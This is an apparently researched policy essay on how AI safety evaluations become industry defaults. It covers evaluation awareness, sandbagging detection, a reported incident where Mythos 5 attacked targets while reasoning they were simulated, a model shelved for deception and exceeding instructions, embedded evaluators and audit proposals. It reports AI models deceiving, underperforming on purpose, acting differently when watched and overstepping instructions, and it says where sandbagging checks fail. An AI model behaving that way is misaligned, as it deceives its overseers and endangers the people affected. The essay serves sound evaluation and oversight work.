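The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

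Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. This does not measure how likely a model is to check unprompted whether it is being tested, and to act on the answer.

A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave well because it expects people to be watching, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Since the bias can go in either direction, no fixed correction to the results can account for it.

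#### The dispute over Mythos 5

The July incident shows how hard it is to separate the two. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

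A model's belief that "this is only a test" is therefore a weak defence of its bad behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The advice is sensible, because a model that mistakes a real office for a simulation could do the same damage there.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of the test. Customers are safer than before if training is the cause, but if the models recognised the test, it has become less informative and customers may be no safer.

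#### How much awareness changes behaviour

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested by altering their internal activity. This shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

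By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. These findings may be compatible, since what a model writes about a test can differ from what influences its behavior.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that the problem is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which included examining the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in more than two-fifths of the transcripts, compared with about a third for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse. Without one, readers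 can't tell how far to adjust the company's other alignment results.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results were unreliable. The decision was honest, but it left the developer and the public without the evidence they had wanted. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested, so a drop in such remarks might mean that models are concealing their awareness.

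Testers who use Inspect could at least measure how easily models recognise their tests as tests. The software behind EvalDetectBench works with any test built for Inspect, so testers could report this measurement next to the main score. A sabotage test that models rarely recognise deserves more weight than one they nearly always recognise.

### Statistical signs of deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging could make any capability score in the table of defaults unreliable, including the cyber scores that governments use to decide which models to review. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of it in the pattern of a model's answers. A student who gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right has probably guessed, cheated or stopped trying, and the same reasoning can apply to a model.

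The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should therefore behave with maximum caution, then gave them HarmBench questions. The models were faking safety rather than a lack of skill, but both distort a score. When the models did this only for one type of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the researchers detected at least 80% of cases from the pattern of answers. The check also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

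When a model was extra cautious on every question, its answers looked like those of a naturally strict model, and the check caught only 35% of cases. A comparison with the model's earlier results caught 84%. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all cases.

These rates will probably be lower for a model that chooses to underperform. The models in the experiment were following a simple instruction, while a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might vary its answers more cleverly. The comparison with past results also requires a record of honest performance, which won't exist if a new model has underperformed since its first test. Adding the method to ordinary benchmarks takes few resources, but a model that passes could still be hiding something.

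### Whether propensity tests are too immature to standardise

A standards committee could reply that it left out propensity tests because they aren't ready. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the statement of research priorities mentioned at the start, partly supports this view. It notes that simple design features can greatly change the results of tests of AI systems' values, and it lists assessing propensities and loss of control among the subjects that need research. Li and colleagues call the problem of measuring models' tendency to act on test awareness "nascent".

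A compulsory test might also quickly become ineffective. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study suggesting that models may behave more safely because they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. A sabotage test that every developer had to run would soon appear in online articles, code and discussions, and so in training data. Companies might keep running it for years after it stopped detecting problems.

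These are good reasons not to write one fixed set of scenarios into a standard, or to set a pass mark for sabotage. They are much weaker reasons for leaving the subject out of the standard, because the tests that did become defaults are also immature. Most benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results without statistical tests, and three of HELM Safety's four refusal datasets barely distinguish between the models they rank. A committee that rejects propensity tests for such flaws should explain why it accepts them in a refusal benchmark.

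China's GB/T 45654 sets limits on refusals, so a standard can cover some propensities. But sabotage is harder to test for, because provoking and recognising it takes much more effort than counting refusals.

A committee could now standardise how sabotage and deception tests are reported and leave the choice of scenarios open. It could require testers to state how many different opportunities the model had to misbehave, how many times each was repeated, how often people disagreed with the automated grader, and how often the model recognised the test. A company could still run 20 easy scenarios and announce that it had found no sabotage, but customers would see the number and could work out that a test of that size would miss a 2% rate of sabotage about two times in three.

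## Whether developers follow the defaults, and whether there should be one

The case for caring who sets evaluation defaults has five steps:

1. A few evaluation methods become defaults.
2. Those defaults persist, sometimes after better methods exist.
3. The current defaults leave out some misalignment risks.
4. The risks they leave out get less attention and weaker safeguards.
5. It therefore matters for alignment who sets the defaults.

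The fourth step links a committee's document to what happens inside an AI company. If developers test rigorously for deception and sabotage even when no standard requires it, gaps in the standards do much less harm.

### Whether a missing risk gets neglected

Some evidence supports the fourth step. The EU's Code of Practice names loss of control as a risk, and the AI Office set aside part of its funding for developing tests specifically for it.

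The usual timing of tests may have had a similar effect. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development, while OpenAI's models were taking a cyber capability test. Taylor recounts that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A team also watching for unauthorised behaviour might have noticed sooner, but the delay could equally be a sign of ordinary weak security.

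Research on AI agents shows a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and finds that they concentrate on outside pressures and interactions, and under-represent failures that start inside the agent. The fourth step predicts this pattern, but sabotage is hard to test for, which could keep it out of both the standards and the research even if neither influenced the other.

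### What leading developers test anyway

The best evidence against the fourth step is that leading developers already run the kind of test most defaults omit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates misalignment evaluations as highly feasible and notes that many companies and outside groups run them. OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5 for scheming, deception and attempts to subvert oversight, and it says it lets outside teams use their own methods. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said then that long simulations of difficult situations were becoming a significant focus for its alignment team because they are likely to catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss.

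These tests can lead a developer to give up a major release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Most of the defaults don't test for these two kinds of misaligned behaviour.

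The decision was partly subject to outside rules, because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code. But the Code sets no pass mark for deception, and no law or standard obliged OpenAI to act on these results.

Developers' own alignment testing relies little on the official documents, but it does rely on a small number of shared tools and specialists. METR and Apollo Research both use Inspect, METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI built its sabotage test on Anthropic's Petri. A flaw in one of these tools could affect the results of several organisations.

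### Why voluntary tests may not be enough

Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but objects that a private company made it. A developer earns more when its model is the best on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, companies trying to catch up may not. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

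The Astra case fits this argument poorly, because commercial pressure favoured release and OpenAI resisted it. Some people will call the announcement a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful, but Jackson thinks this is unlikely to be the whole story, since investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. Still, one good decision doesn't show what OpenAI will do when its finances are worse or a rival is further ahead.

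Voluntary tests are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* found no protocol that covered several aspects of safety and had been applied consistently across the leading models. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had also attacked software suppliers in AISI's simulations. Without a common test, outsiders can't easily tell how much worse the shelved model was than GPT-6 Astra.

The fourth step is therefore too strong as a claim about every developer. OpenAI and Anthropic give deception serious attention even though most defaults don't cover it. The claim is more plausible for a small company that builds an agent on a downloaded model, or for a hospital that buys an agent. Neither is likely to have an alignment team, so what they test will depend much more on the available guidance and software. But there is little direct evidence about what such organisations do.

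### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

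The table describes three of these arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions and decides what falls within the agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, but must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who aren't pre-approved |
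| Transluce at OpenAI | A team spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

The terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

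Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to evaluation methods because it examines the tests themselves. If OpenAI's deception test mostly measured whether a model gives polite answers, an outsider with the transcripts could find out. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, since sabotage inside a company can do harm long before release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

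METR's work at Anthropic shows that, under such terms, an outside evaluator can publicly disagree with the company it evaluates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

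Readers could check less of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, which is better than leaving the gaps unexplained. However, outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

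OpenAI's programme has attracted more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Transluce says its access is less than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

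Both sides of the argument about voluntary testing can cite this episode. Anthropic's promise pushed a competitor to make one too, so rivalry can raise standards as well as lower them. But nobody had defined "employee-like", and OpenAI could deliver less without breaking any rule.

Embedded evaluation may also be producing its own default. OpenAI told NPR that it hopes to help establish best practices for the industry. METR is working with both companies, and earlier in 2026 it applied the same assessment process to several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant shared its most capable internal models and approved which private information METR could disclose, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. If other developers copy these first agreements, company control over redactions could become the normal condition of access, and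 later evaluators would find it hard to negotiate better terms.

### One shared method or several

Supporters of a shared method argue that results are hard to compare without one. Jackson and colleagues warn that without standard methods of risk assessment, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also complains that tests are inconsistent, according to EconoTimes. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on turning findings into evaluation protocols that organisations can share. Taylor wants the American government to publish common tests.

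Sharing also saves money. A small developer that can't afford to build a good sabotage test might be able to run one that someone else has built and checked.

Those who prefer several methods worry about settling too early. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns of "premature convergence on a small set of protocols or environments", which could narrow what counts as competence. After testing OpenAI's models, Anthropic similarly said that such test scenarios involve so many choices that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that open-ended exploration can uncover risks that tests of known problems miss.

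When evaluators share a method, they can also all miss the same things. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that if testers follow the draft American guidelines for automated benchmarks by focusing narrowly on accuracy, they won't measure how consistently a system answers, what sources it uses or whether its safety mechanisms hold. A shared method may leave out local knowledge too. Branford and Kraft favour evaluation designed for each use. Qiao and colleagues want different national systems to coexist, but with common public tools.

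An invented example shows when several tests are better than one. Suppose there are five tests whose errors are independent, and each wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must pass the same single test | 20% | 5% |
| A company tries all five and reports its best result | 67% | Almost never |
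| A company must pass all five | 0.03% | 23% |

Five tests are much worse than one if the company can choose which result to publish, but much better if it has to publish them all. The third rule would delay nearly a quarter of safe models, so a regulator might treat a single failure as a reason to investigate the model rather than ban it.

The assumption that the tests are independent is doubtful. If a model recognises all five simulations as tests, it may pass them all for that reason, and the other four then add almost no evidence to the first. Five teams that use the same software, automated grader and style of scenario are, for many purposes, using one method, even if their tests have different names.

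Several writers would standardise some parts of the method and leave others open, but they disagree about which parts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* proposes common risk categories and a deliberate mix of testing methods. *Interactive Evaluation* would standardise how testers state and report their claims but keep test environments varied. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators describe an attacker's skills and resources in common terms, which would make their disagreements visible without requiring everyone to adopt one threat model.

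A shared reporting format looks safer than a shared list of risks. If everyone uses the same list and it omits sabotage, nobody will test for sabotage, however varied their tests are. An incomplete reporting format does less damage because testers can still study risks it leaves out.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

#### Expiry dates

Methods could lapse unless somebody renews them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, suggests that findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The same rule could apply to tests. A sabotage test might expire when models start to recognise most of its scenarios, and a token limit might expire when newer models keep improving beyond it. The Network's 2025 finding that extra tokens barely helped would have lapsed under this rule.

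Such a trigger is better than a fixed date, because some tests stop being useful within months and others last for years. But somebody has to monitor it, and each replacement interrupts the record of past scores. If a test that a law relies on expires before its replacement is ready, companies may have no recognised way to comply.

#### Standards for process

A standard can govern how evaluators work without specifying the test items. For example, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to follow a standard process while auditors choose their own methods and criteria.

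Standards for the evaluation process go out of date slowly and don't leak test questions into training data. But a developer can follow a careful process and still run a poor test, so these standards also need a few requirements about the test itself, such as reporting how many different opportunities for sabotage the model had.

#### A statement of what nobody tested

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes that every benchmark should declare the languages, legal systems and uses it does and doesn't represent. Taylor wants public evaluations to report how much remains unmeasured. For misalignment, testers could fill in a short form that lists deception, sabotage, deliberate underperformance and exceeding permissions, describing the test for each or writing "not tested".

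This remedy would take the least effort, and it would help most where the fourth step is most plausible. A hospital that received a capability score would see four blank entries beside it and could ask about them. But testers might respond with standard disclaimers that nobody reads, and companies that fear lawsuits may prefer vague wording. The form also can't cover a risk that nobody has thought of, and whoever writes its headings gains some of the influence that the form is meant to limit.

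#### Reserved funding for propensity tests

Dedicated funding for propensity tests would address the shortage that standards committees can cite when they leave the subject out. *A Translational Note* makes a related proposal, that evaluation outside Western countries become a recurring budget item. It compares the problem with the under-representation of women in drug trials. In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a guideline that made including women a standing expectation, and the paper argues that goodwill alone wouldn't have achieved this.

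METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. A public fund could still support institutes that attract fewer donors and pay for tests covering languages or uses that the leading groups neglect. But many safety benchmarks go largely unused, and new ones could too. A fund would probably achieve more if it also paid to maintain good tests and run them on new models, though it would then have less to spend on untried ideas.

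#### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose the most ambitious remedy. Auditors with deep access to private information would check a developer's safety claims and assess its whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. One of their four risk categories is unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal, so audits would cover misalignment from the start.

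The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

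Audits would reduce a developer's freedom to choose the easiest test, because the auditor would set the criteria. But companies could instead hire the most lenient auditor. The paper's answers include standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends looking urgently for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they judge. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but this may be hard to repeat across the industry.

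Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a different institution, a standards body funded by leading developers and similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Brundage and colleagues would instead create a nonprofit to oversee the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

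Many of the paper's authors work at organisations that could benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though they also know best what outside evaluators can't currently see. They warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

Audits could also have the same gaps as the existing defaults. Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. If best practice still consisted mostly of capability tests, a company could meet that part of the audit without measuring how often its models deceive people. To avoid this, the auditor would have to choose other methods, and the body that accredits auditors would have to allow it.
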